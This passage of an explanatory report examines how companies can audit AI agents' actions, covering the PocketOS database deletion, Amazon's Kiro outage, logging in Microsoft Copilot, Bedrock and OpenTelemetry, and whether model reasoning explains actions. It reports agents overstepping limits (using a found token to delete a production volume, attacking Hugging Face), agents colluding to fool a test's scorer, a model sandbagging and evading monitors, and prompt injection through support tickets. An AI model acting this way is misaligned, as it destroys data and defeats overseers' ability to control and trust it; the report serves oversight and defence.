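Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, and he quotes Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups help if a program corrupts a table, but they are lost if the volume is deleted. Abdelwahab says that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case a data centre fails. According to him, the request also deleted the backups' entries, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Both accounts fit what happened, since the customer could see no recent backup but Railway had a copy from which it could eventually restore everything.

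Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion easy to reverse. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the customer could cancel during that time. Deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway had designed the API for deployment scripts, whose steps an engineer writes in advance, and saw no need to delay deletions that an engineer had planned. After the incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

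This delay is a more dependable remedy than a better page for creating tokens, because it works whichever token the agent finds. However, it doesn't protect data that an agent copies or publishes, because nobody can undo that two days later.

### What anyone could reconstruct at PocketOS

More is publicly known about the PocketOS incident than about Amazon's, but little of that information can have come from Railway's log. According to Railway's *Audit logs*, an entry records the event, the project, the environment, details of the change and the actor, which can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated system. Agents have no separate category, so a call with Crane's token most likely appears as an action by a user. An investigator could learn from such an entry that somebody using Crane's access had deleted the production volume, and when.

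The rest must have come from the computer that ran the agent. Crane and Abdelwahab both print the full command the agent typed into a terminal. Railway's servers receive the request that such a command sends, but not the command itself, so the text probably came from Cursor's history of the session. The details of the credential mismatch, the search for a token and the file where the agent found one probably came from there too. If Cursor had kept no history, or Crane had erased the session, he might reasonably have suspected a thief or a careless colleague.

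Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. The model wrote this afterward, in reply to an angry customer's question, so it isn't a record of what led to the deletion. Crane nevertheless calls it a confession and treats it as testimony. The guess about staging is plausible and consistent with his account of the task, but the answer alone can't confirm that the agent made it.

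The rule the agent quotes in its answer forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that keeps versions of code, and deleting a volume on Railway isn't a git command, which weakens the claim that the agent broke its rules. A sensible engineer would still see that the rule's purpose covers the deletion. Either way, Crane is right that instructions in a prompt are advisory, and that the token and the system that receives the call have to enforce the limits.

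### Whether the same access is more dangerous with an agent

Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true, so narrowing the role's permissions protects the service from mistakes by engineers and agents alike.

Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that a person could have made the same error but didn't. This is a fair complaint about Amazon's wording, but one outage can't show how often people and agents make such errors. The Decoder finds it awkward for Amazon that it introduced peer review only after the incidents. That objection seems weak, since a company would add peer review after a user error.

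Abdelwahab makes the better case against Amazon's position, although blaming an unpredictable agent could also play down his own company's part. He argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A person also knows that "production" matters more than "staging", even when the API treats them identically. After a mistake, a person tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. He offers no measurements, and plenty of engineers have deleted the wrong database. Still, the PocketOS agent fits the first two points well. When it had a login problem in a test system, it searched the company's files for someone else's token and used it to delete a disk, which few human contractors would do.

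The risk of losing his job or ending up in court helps restrain a contractor. Parkinson and colleagues note that earlier schemes for limiting employees' access relied on similar deterrence, because staff who used too much could expect an audit. An agent has no fear of audit, they write, so a system must enforce the agent's limits. Excessive permissions were often tolerable because the employees who held them had reasons not to use them, and an agent given the same permissions lacks those reasons.

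Speed also increases the risk, even if an agent is as careful as a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one change in 10,000 is a disaster. An engineer who makes 50 changes a week would cause a disaster about every four years, while an agent with the same error rate that makes 2,000 would cause one about every five weeks. Reviewers would have less time for each change. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Fortune (2026) on 11 March that he had no argument against deploying AI, only against "speed for its own sake".

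Nobody has published error rates that would show whether mistakes are more common with AI tools. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they are. A week after Olejnik's remarks, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents about a later "trend of incidents" had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, the reference no longer appeared by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. Amazon could compare its engineers' error rates with its agents' under the same roles only if its logs distinguish the two, which they cannot do if they treat the agent as an extension of the engineer.

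The same access is probably more dangerous with an agent than with an engineer, mainly because an agent takes more actions and lacks the deterrents that restrain a person. Amazon is still right to focus the repair on permissions, because a company can remove a permission from a role the same day but can't correct a model's judgement in any comparable way.

Neither side makes much of the fact that a person and an agent with the same permissions often use different interfaces. A PocketOS employee who wanted to delete a volume would quite likely have used Railway's dashboard, which allowed 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately.

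### How much a personal GitHub token hands over

Railway's account token is a typical personal credential, and so is the broad GitHub token in Parkinson and colleagues' example of the coding assistant. The user in that example has 50 repositories, 48 of them private, and the assistant has about 40 tools. If every tool worked in every repository, there would be about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but summarising one repository's issues takes two of them.

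An attacker has already exploited this excess in at least one demonstration. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this.

People keep using the broad token because they would otherwise have to create another narrow one in GitHub's settings for almost every new task. Companies can partly solve this by building a GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own name. The app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. If an agent got a new token this way for each task, any token it left in a file would be useless to another agent that found it months later. Parkinson and colleagues go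 further and propose authority that expands and contracts during a task, but they have not yet tested the idea.

Railway now gives similar advice in its instructions for AI agents, telling them to choose the narrowest token that does the job. On the same page, it tells coding agents on a user's machine to use Railway's command-line program, which works through the user's own login. The user controls the sign-in, but afterwards the agent again acts as that user.

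### When the engineer changes job

An agent set up with someone's credentials may keep running after that person changes teams or leaves. Its access then depends on whether its permissions change when the person's do or stay with the token. Railway has both kinds of token.

An agent using an account token can do whatever the token's owner is currently allowed to do. If the owner loses access to a project, the agent should lose it too, and it may stop working without anyone on the project team knowing why. More worryingly, if the company promotes the owner to administrator, an agent she built to summarise error messages gains administrator permissions the same day, although its task hasn't changed.

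A workspace token reaches everything in its workspace, whatever happens to the person who created it. Railway's *Access groups*, which explains how to restrict people to certain projects, warns that turning the feature on "does not change what a workspace token can reach". A company could therefore move an engineer off the payments project and still have her old agent working there with full access. To stop it, somebody has to know that the token exists and delete it by hand. Under OAuth, the access tokens expire within an hour, but the program can renew them until the user withdraws the grant, and a user who has left the company has little reason to do so.

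Companies usually find forgotten permissions by looking for ones that nobody has used for some months. This catches a former employee's idle login but misses an agent that still runs every night, because its permissions are in regular use and therefore appear necessary. The action log may make the problem worse by listing the agent's calls under the name of someone who no longer knows what it does. A company can avoid this by recording which agent uses each token and which current employee is responsible for it, and by checking that list whenever someone changes jobs.

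## What standard logs keep and omit: Microsoft 365 Copilot, AWS and OpenTelemetry

Crane could explain the PocketOS deletion because the editor on his computer had apparently kept a history of the agent's session. A company whose agents run on a cloud platform depends more on the platform's logs, and the default settings largely determine what those contain. Microsoft 365, the office suite, automatically logs exchanges with its assistant Copilot but stores the wording elsewhere. AWS logs the full text of prompts only if a customer turns this on. Under OpenTelemetry, an open standard for programs that report on their own operation, prompt text is captured only on request.

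### Microsoft's audit record

Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. It works with the signed-in user's own authority, so it can open only what that user can open. Administrators search its audit records in Purview, Microsoft's collection of compliance tools. Microsoft turns on audit logging for organisations by default, and Copilot's records need no setup beyond that.

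Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes two sample records from December 2023. In one, someone used Copilot in Word with AboutElephants.docx open. The record contains the user's login name, the time, the network address, the application and the document's location. It lists two messages by number, marks one as the prompt and the other as the reply, and gives an identifier for the conversation thread. It has no field for the text of either message, so a reader can't tell whether the user asked for a summary or a rewrite.

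Microsoft's full list of fields also includes the name and version of any agent involved, the plugins it could use, and the name and version of the model. For each file Copilot opened, the record includes an identifier, a location, any sensitivity label, the kind of access (such as read or modify) and whether the access succeeded. Some fields may be empty. The elephant record has no model information, and the other sample has a model name but no version.

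Each file also has a flag for whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in it. In the svc-support case, that flag could have pointed to one of the forty tickets. But the detector only flags attacks it recognises, so an investigator can't assume an unflagged file is harmless.

These defaults apply to Microsoft's own products. A customer who wants similar records for other companies' AI applications has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing, and Purview then keeps those records for 180 days.

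Companies can build their own agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft states that the audit log for these agents omits the text of conversations and includes "only the transcript thread ID". The log also excludes some of the channels through which people can talk to an agent, but Microsoft does not list them on the same page. Another product, Agent 365, lets a company manage agents much as it manages employees' accounts. Microsoft audits these agents automatically, including their calls to tools and to other agents, but its search tool for legal cases covers only their exchanges with people. An investigator could therefore learn from the audit log that an agent had called a tool, but be unable to find the text of that exchange using the legal search tool.

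### Where Microsoft keeps the wording

Microsoft stores the text of prompts and replies in a hidden folder in the Copilot user's mailbox. According to Microsoft, neither users nor administrators are supposed to open this folder directly, but compliance staff can search it. If the user leaves the company, Microsoft keeps any messages covered by a retention policy in an inactive mailbox, where compliance staff can still find them.

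Programs can also retrieve the text. *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) shows an exported record that contains the user's question word for word.

Microsoft's overview of Purview's features confusingly says that "prompts and responses are captured in the unified audit log". The log records that a prompt and a response occurred, but it has no field for their text. An administrator who relied on the overview might save the audit log after an incident, let the mailbox copies expire, and later find that she had kept the message numbers but lost the text.

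The audit record identifies a file that Copilot read but doesn't include its contents. If somebody edits the file afterwards, the investigator sees a different text from the one the model processed. Someone who planted an instruction in a shared document could delete it the next day. Microsoft offers a retention label that preserves each file as it was when Copilot referred to it, but an administrator has to apply the label before the incident.

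### File reads missing from the Copilot log

For at least a year, some of Copilot's audit records left out files that it had read. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, disclosed the fault in August 2025 in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. While generating log entries to test a product, he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the record listing it. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately by phrasing a request in a certain way.

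A dishonest employee could have used this to read confidential files before leaving for a competitor. SharePoint, where Microsoft 365 keeps shared files, normally logs each file a user opens. Korman explains that when Copilot opens the file, the log has only a Copilot record. He thinks this is correct, since the user didn't open the file directly, but it meant that when the Copilot record was incomplete, there was no second entry.

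Korman reported the fault on 4 July, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the day after. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a later test with a similar request, in which the audit record listed the files as it should. This was a single test by an independent writer, but the result agrees with what Microsoft told Korman. The writer also noticed that the copy in the user's mailbox now seemed to list the files Copilot had consulted, which would give investigators a second place to look.

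Microsoft decided not to tell its customers about the fault, and didn't assign it a CVE number, the public reference that security staff use to track a known flaw. It first told Korman that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. When he objected that its published policy was different, it replied that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this reason fits the policy, though he disagrees with the policy.

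The argument about automatic fixes works badly for a fault in a log, though it works for most flaws because the fix leaves the customer with nothing to do. Fixing the log makes future records complete but leaves the old ones wrong, and only the customer knows which decisions depended on them. A company that had cleared an employee of copying files because the log showed no access, for example, would want to reopen the case. Korman also mentions companies that rely on these logs to comply with American health-privacy law.

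Nobody has published an estimate of how many records were incomplete, and a customer couldn't work it out from the log. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, a German news report, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the fault in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The report calls the logs "falsified", which suggests an intent to deceive that nobody has shown. Its complaint that Microsoft had a year to act on a public warning seems fair.

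Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that between 29 August and 25 September 2025 Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes that administrators made to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four kinds of event later became unreliable again, and still was in March 2026. These gaps matter because someone who wanted to misuse an agent might well begin by changing its authentication or turning off its logging.

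### Amazon Bedrock's invocation log

CloudTrail, AWS's action log, records calls to AWS services and the identity behind each call. After an agent deleted an environment, as Kiro did, an investigator would look there for the role that made the deletion. An agent that connects directly to a database with a password is not calling an AWS service, so its queries would normally appear only in the database's own log.

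AWS logs the text of prompts through a separate feature in Bedrock, its language model service. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this feature is off by default. When a customer turns it on, it records the full request and response for each supported call, along with the time, the request and model identifiers, and the identity that made the call.

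The entries are very informative for an agent because of how its harness works. Suppose svc-support's harness uses Bedrock, and a manager asks how many customers are still on an old tariff.

1. The harness sends the manager's question to the model, which returns a request to query the customer table. Bedrock logs the question and the requested query in one entry.
2. The harness runs the query. Bedrock plays no part in this step and logs nothing.
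3. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again, now including the 4,812 rows. Bedrock logs all of it in a second entry, with the model's answer.

From the second entry alone, a reader could answer most of the questions that the database's action log leaves open. It contains what the manager asked, what the model requested and what it got back. If the model had also read forty tickets, the entry would include their text as the model received it, so nobody could hide an injected instruction by editing a ticket later.

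However, a log entry can hold only 100 KB of input. If each customer row takes 100 bytes, 4,812 rows come to about 480 KB. Bedrock saves larger texts as separate files in S3, AWS's file storage, if the customer has set up a location for them. A customer who chose only CloudWatch, the other destination, would probably lose the longest prompts, and an agent's prompts get longer as it reads more.

The log can also miss entire agents. The setting covers one account in one AWS region, so an agent that uses a model in another region needs logging there too. Bedrock has more than one endpoint for calling models, and the log captures calls through only one. A company could turn on logging, see entries arrive, and not notice that one team's agent was missing.

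The identity in each entry is the AWS role under which the harness calls the model, not the manager or svc-support, which exists only in the database. If all staff share one harness with one role, every entry has the same identity. The harness can attach its own labels to each call, such as a team name in AWS's example, and a developer could use a label to record who typed the request. The label field is the one field that Bedrock doesn't fill in itself, so it's only as reliable as the harness.

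### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry defines a common format in which programs describe their operations. It doesn't store these descriptions, so a company sends them to storage of its choice. The basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start and an end, such as one call to a model. The field names are standard, so a company can change its model supplier or its monitoring software without rewriting its searches.

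OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets a requirement level for each field. Every span must name the kind of operation and the model's provider. Spans should include a conversation identifier when the program has one, and the conventions recommend including the model's name and the length of the prompt and reply. The messages sent to the model, its replies, the standing instructions and the list of available tools are all "Opt-In", so a program leaves them out unless someone enables them.

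The main reason is privacy. The conventions warn that messages are "likely to contain sensitive information", and they allow developers to filter or shorten the text. Tool lists are optional because they can be long. With the default settings, a company could chart its support agent's running costs and failure rate but couldn't see what anyone asked it.

When a company does capture messages, it gets a structured history. In one example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls the get_weather tool with Paris as the location, and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". The call and the result share an identifier, so a program can match them even if the model calls several tools at once.

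The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a short notice, directs readers to a separate repository for the current version, and field names may change again. Even a finished standard would only describe how to report an agent's work, and someone would still have to build the reporting into the harness.

### The svc-support read in each system

The table shows what each system would log about the read of 4,812 customers. The Microsoft entry applies if the company built the agent in Copilot Studio and kept its customer list in a SharePoint file. The AWS entry covers Bedrock's invocation log. The OpenTelemetry entry applies if the harness reports each call to the model and the developer has added no fields.

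| | Microsoft Purview audit record | Bedrock invocation log | OpenTelemetry span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Recorded by default | Recorded if switched on, but as the role that called the model | Not recorded |
| Human user | Recorded by default | Not recorded, unless the harness adds a label | Not recorded |
| Time | Recorded by default | Recorded if switched on | Recorded by default |
| Call and arguments | File and kind of access recorded by default, but no query | Recorded if switched on | Recorded if switched on |
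| Result | Success or failure recorded by default, but no data | Recorded if switched on, in the next call's input | Recorded if switched on |
| Prompt | Not recorded, except for its identifier (the text is in the mailbox) | Recorded if switched on | Recorded if switched on |
| Documents read | References recorded by default | Text recorded if switched on | Text recorded if switched on |
| Model version | Recorded by default, sometimes blank | Recorded if switched on | Recorded by default where known |
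| Reasoning | Not recorded | Recorded if switched on, where the model returns it | Recorded if switched on, where the model returns it |
| Approval | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Microsoft's default logs are the best of the three for finding out who used an agent and which files it opened. Bedrock's log is better for finding out what the model received, but a company has it only if it turned logging on. No system in the table puts both the user's identity and the full text in one record without extra work.

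The logs cover the bottom two rows least well. A log of the model's output includes reasoning only if the model's supplier returns it, and whether that text explains the action is a separate and difficult question. None of the systems has a field for approval, probably because approval happens in the harness, so an investigator would have to look in the harness's own files.

### Joining an action to its prompt

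Suppose the company has the database's action log and has switched on Bedrock's invocation log. An investigator starts with the action log entry showing that svc-support read 4,812 rows at 14:07:32. She wants to find the model call that led to it.

The two logs share no identifier. Bedrock gives each model call a request identifier, but the database never receives it. The account names don't match either. She can only compare times, so she looks for model calls that finished shortly before 14:07:32. The agent works on several tickets at once, and she finds eleven calls in the preceding ten seconds. Three of them produced a request to read the customer table. The database's log entry doesn't include the query, so any of the three could match it.

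She might still find the answer by counting rows. The rows each query returned are in the next model call of the same conversation, so she could look for the conversation that received 4,812. This fails if two conversations ran the same query, or if the company lost the long prompts. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, she would have no text to compare.

Her job would be much easier with Copilot. The audit record has a thread identifier and message numbers, and the stored conversation belongs to the same thread. A Purview tool uses them to fetch the text, although Microsoft promises only that the tool "attempts to retrieve" it. Microsoft can arrange this because it runs the assistant, the file storage and the log. In the svc-support case, three separate programs would have to use the same identifier.

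The harness is the obvious place to create one, since it handles both the model call and the tool call. It could make up an identifier for each task, attach it to the model call as a label in Bedrock or as the conversation identifier in OpenTelemetry, and add it to the query as a comment. A database that logs the comment would then produce a line like this:

`2026-09-15 14:07:32   svc-support   READ   customers   4,812 rows   OK   task=7f3a`

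The investigator searches the prompt record for 7f3a and finds the conversation, even if fifty others ran in the same minute. Ordinary code in the harness, not the model, should add the identifier. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the model use the identifier of someone else's task, and the log would attribute the action to the wrong person.

This works only if the receiving system can record the identifier. A company can configure its own database to log comments, but it can't add a field to another company's log. Railway's audit log, for instance, has no obvious field for an identifier. For a call to such a service, the harness would have to save the time and details of the request with its own identifier, and the investigator would again have to compare times, though with better information.

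### Whether to store prompts at all

Companies have good reasons for leaving prompts out of their logs, most obviously privacy. Employees ask assistants about illnesses, grievances and colleagues. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompts in a log that all administrators can read would be "a major privacy violation". It adds that an attacker who took over one administrator's account could then collect the whole company's confidential questions from one place.

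Prompts also contain secrets. In the Supabase scenario, a log of the model's input would contain the working tokens from the private table. The company would then have a second copy of those tokens, possibly under weaker controls than the table.

Logging every model call in full takes a lot of space because the harness resends the conversation with each call. If a task makes 20 calls and each adds 5 KB of new text, the conversation ends up at 100 KB, but the log receives 5 KB, then 10 KB, then 15 KB and so on, for a total of 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 KB. A log that saved each message once would need about a tenth of the space. Storage is cheap enough that volume rarely determines whether to keep full logs for one agent, though it could for a company with thousands of agents.

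Litigation gives lawyers a reason to prefer shorter records. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a concern from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant, even if Copilot only accessed them briefly during a search. But this risk comes from the list of files, which Microsoft logs by default, so a company would still face it if it refused to store prompts.

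To protect privacy, the harness can redact card numbers, passwords and tokens before it saves a prompt, since these often have a recognisable form. A sentence about somebody's illness is much harder to recognise. Redaction can also destroy evidence an investigator needs, particularly when a program cuts long texts short, because an attacker can put an instruction at the end of a long ticket.

Separate storage preserves the evidence and is usually better. Microsoft does this for Copilot. The audit record identifies the message, and anyone who wants to read the text in Purview's reports needs a special role from Microsoft. Prowler, which makes a tool for checking cloud security settings, similarly recommends that companies encrypt Bedrock's logs, give access to as few people as possible and limit how long they keep them. Access restrictions have to apply to software as well as people. If a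 company saved its prompts in ordinary cloud storage and ran its agents on an account like the one Unit 42 examined, which could read every file in the project, any of those agents could read everyone's prompts.

A time limit on stored messages reduces what a thief or an opposing lawyer can get, but deletion takes longer than the set period. Microsoft warns that a message due for deletion after one day may remain searchable for up to 16 days, and a legal hold stops deletion. Administrators can also set retention to zero days, which leaves an investigator with identifiers for messages that are soon deleted.

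How long a company should keep prompts depends on how long it takes to notice a problem. Crane learned of the PocketOS deletion almost at once, so a week of prompts would have been plenty. The victim of the Supabase ticket attack might not learn of it until somebody used a stolen token months later, and a company that kept prompts for 30 days would have deleted the conversation by then. It could keep the task identifiers for as long as the action log, since they take up little space and reveal little by themselves. If it found something suspicious before the prompts were deleted, it could then preserve the relevant conversations and let the rest expire.

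## Whether recorded reasoning explains an action

Suppose the task identifier leads the investigator to the conversation behind the 4,812 rows. She learns that a manager asked how many customers were still on an old tariff, and that the model had just read a ticket containing an instruction to collect customers' addresses. She still doesn't know which of the two led the agent to fetch the whole table. If the company also kept the model's reasoning, she might find a sentence such as "I'll fetch the customer table so I can count the old tariffs", which would seem to rule out the ticket as the cause.

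Recorded reasoning is weaker evidence of why an agent acted than it looks. If the harness saved the prompt correctly, the record shows what the model received. A reasoning record shows only that the model produced those words, and the model's account of why it acted may be incomplete or wrong.

A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it. Reasoning written before a tool call can therefore influence the call, which makes it better evidence than the "confession" that Crane's agent wrote after the deletion. But the ticket is also part of the earlier text, so it can affect the call through calculations inside the model even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

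### What OpenAI gives its customers

Many companies that run agents can't log the full reasoning because their model provider doesn't return it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide written when GPT-5.5 was the company's recommended model, states that OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning. Developers must request a summary to receive one, and some must first verify their organisation with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which covers older models, says the company shows only summaries for safety reasons.

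Customers still pay for the reasoning they can't read. OpenAI counts text in tokens, which are short units of text unrelated to the tokens used as credentials. In one sample reply in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can read only about 14% of the output.

OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form for customers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations. Their harness keeps the encrypted text and sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue where it stopped. The customer can save this text but can't read it.

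Companies that want the full reasoning text, often called the "chain of thought" (CoT), can run gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop old reasoning from the prompt once the model has given its final answer. To keep a complete record, a harness therefore has to save each piece of reasoning when the model produces it, not just the latest prompt.

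| Record | Can the company log it? | Can an investigator read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning of a model that OpenAI hosts | No | No |
| Summary of that reasoning | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Encrypted reasoning | Yes, on request | No |
| Length of the reasoning | Yes | Yes, but it's only a number |
| Full reasoning of gpt-oss on the company's own servers | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries in 2025 for the models they were then releasing.

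Information can also be lost when a model's reasoning is summarized. OpenAI's guide includes a reasoning summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" According to the summary, the model considered adding "just a hint of that charm" to its answer, but the answer was "The capital of France is Paris." An investigator who found a similar mismatch while examining a database deletion couldn't tell whether the model had changed its plan or the summary had described it badly.

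Summaries have also been least reliable for agents. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff calls missing summaries "known and expected" for two older models, particularly when the request includes tools. An agent's requests nearly always include them. The reply adds that OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models. A company that relies on summaries should still check that they arrive when its agent calls a tool, not only when it answers a question.

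According to OpenAI's guide, the company's models discard their reasoning between turns of a conversation but keep the questions and answers. If a user later asks a model why it deleted a file, it has to answer without the reasoning it produced at the time. It can reread what it did, as the user can, and offer a plausible explanation.

### Experiments with planted hints

To find out whether reasoning text states the real cause of an answer, researchers need another way to know the cause. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, first alone and then with a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option C. If the model answered B without the hint and C with it, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then read the reasoning to see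 whether it mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was also longer on average, so an investigator shouldn't trust an account just because it is detailed. Both models are now old, and we can infer little about current ones from these percentages.

They do show how little an omission can prove. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the ticket caused the agent to fetch the table. Suppose also that the model mentions a real influence 25% of the time and never invents a false one. She reads the reasoning and finds nothing about the ticket. The chance that the ticket was the cause falls to

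(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%.

Under these assumptions, she has learned hardly anything from the absence of the ticket's instruction in the recorded reasoning. If the instruction had appeared there as the reason for the query, she would have had a strong lead.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem for longer tasks. A model can take a quiz answer from a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. An agent that spends a day repairing a program has to keep track of what it has tried, and much of that is likely to appear in its text. Deciding to fetch a table instead of counting its rows, however, is more like answering the quiz question than repairing the program.

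### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, or less "monitorable". Monitorability only partly overlaps with the question in Anthropic's experiment, because reasoning might omit the cause of an answer and still contain enough clues for a reader to notice that something is wrong.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

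OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They are therefore weak evidence about an ordinary support agent, which nobody has told to hide anything. But the decline appears to extend beyond those tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a sceptical commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Astra's system card, the longer technical report, where OpenAI says monitorability also fell in its "standard" evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same report's finding of "significantly lower" monitorability at most output lengths.

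Astra can also shape its reasoning on request much better than Sol. On OpenAI's measure, Astra scored 60.9% and Sol 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI had earlier reported that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. It found this reassuring because a model that can't edit its reasoning can't easily remove evidence from it, but that reassurance is much weaker for Astra.

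OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, so it argues that a model that needs to write out a long plan would probably still have to write it legibly. The risk would then be mostly confined to tasks that take little reasoning, which fits the contrast between the quiz question and the day's repair. That offers little reassurance in the svc-support case, where one short query was enough to expose every customer.

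OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The comparison would be more convincing if both models were equally easy to monitor. If the software that raised the flags relied partly on the models' reasoning, Astra's lower count could be partly due to misbehaviour that the software missed.

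People disagree about why Astra's reasoning has become less informative. Forkast blames a design called recurrent depth, in which the model repeats some of its internal calculations before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worry mainly about the precedent, not necessarily about Astra itself. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on a common industry standard.

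Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile", meaning that it might not last. OpenAI says it wants to preserve this method, and that auditors also need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### The Hugging Face incident, with the reasoning kept

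An attack in July 2026 is the best recent example of what full reasoning adds to an investigation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

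Hugging Face investigated first, using records of actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with the help of AI agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later, fuller account. By then Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions from logs that the attackers had left in a rented computing environment. It concluded that the attacker, which it called "the agent", had tried to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions.

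Hugging Face could infer a good deal from the agent's actions, without relying on anything the agent wrote about itself. Adrien Carreira, an employee, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command sent to the company's cloud systems included a setting that simulates the command without running it. He reasonably took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

In the second investigation, the investigators had access to the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days the three spent at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300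 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning. OpenAI could supply these because it made the models and ran the agents, whereas one of its customers would have had summaries of the reasoning at best.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal solutions.

The transcripts show why. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved through the specified weakness, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But their reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they looked for a way to fool it, and hoped Hugging Face held clues. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

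An action log would make this behaviour look bizarre. It would show agents that already had the right answers declining to submit them and, about two days later, breaking into another company. An investigator would be unlikely to guess that the agents were afraid of a check that didn't exist, and might guess instead that they were after something bigger.

The remedy also depends on the agents' motive. If they were looking for solutions, Hugging Face and the makers of such tests could remove the incentive by keeping solutions off the site. That would not have stopped agents looking for hints about the scoring program. OpenAI could have removed one cause by withdrawing the impossible tasks.

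Action records also can't show whether an agent knew it was exceeding its task. In the transcripts, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). The difference between misunderstanding a limit and ignoring it matters to a company deciding whether to rewrite its instructions or stop using a model.

### How sure the investigators were

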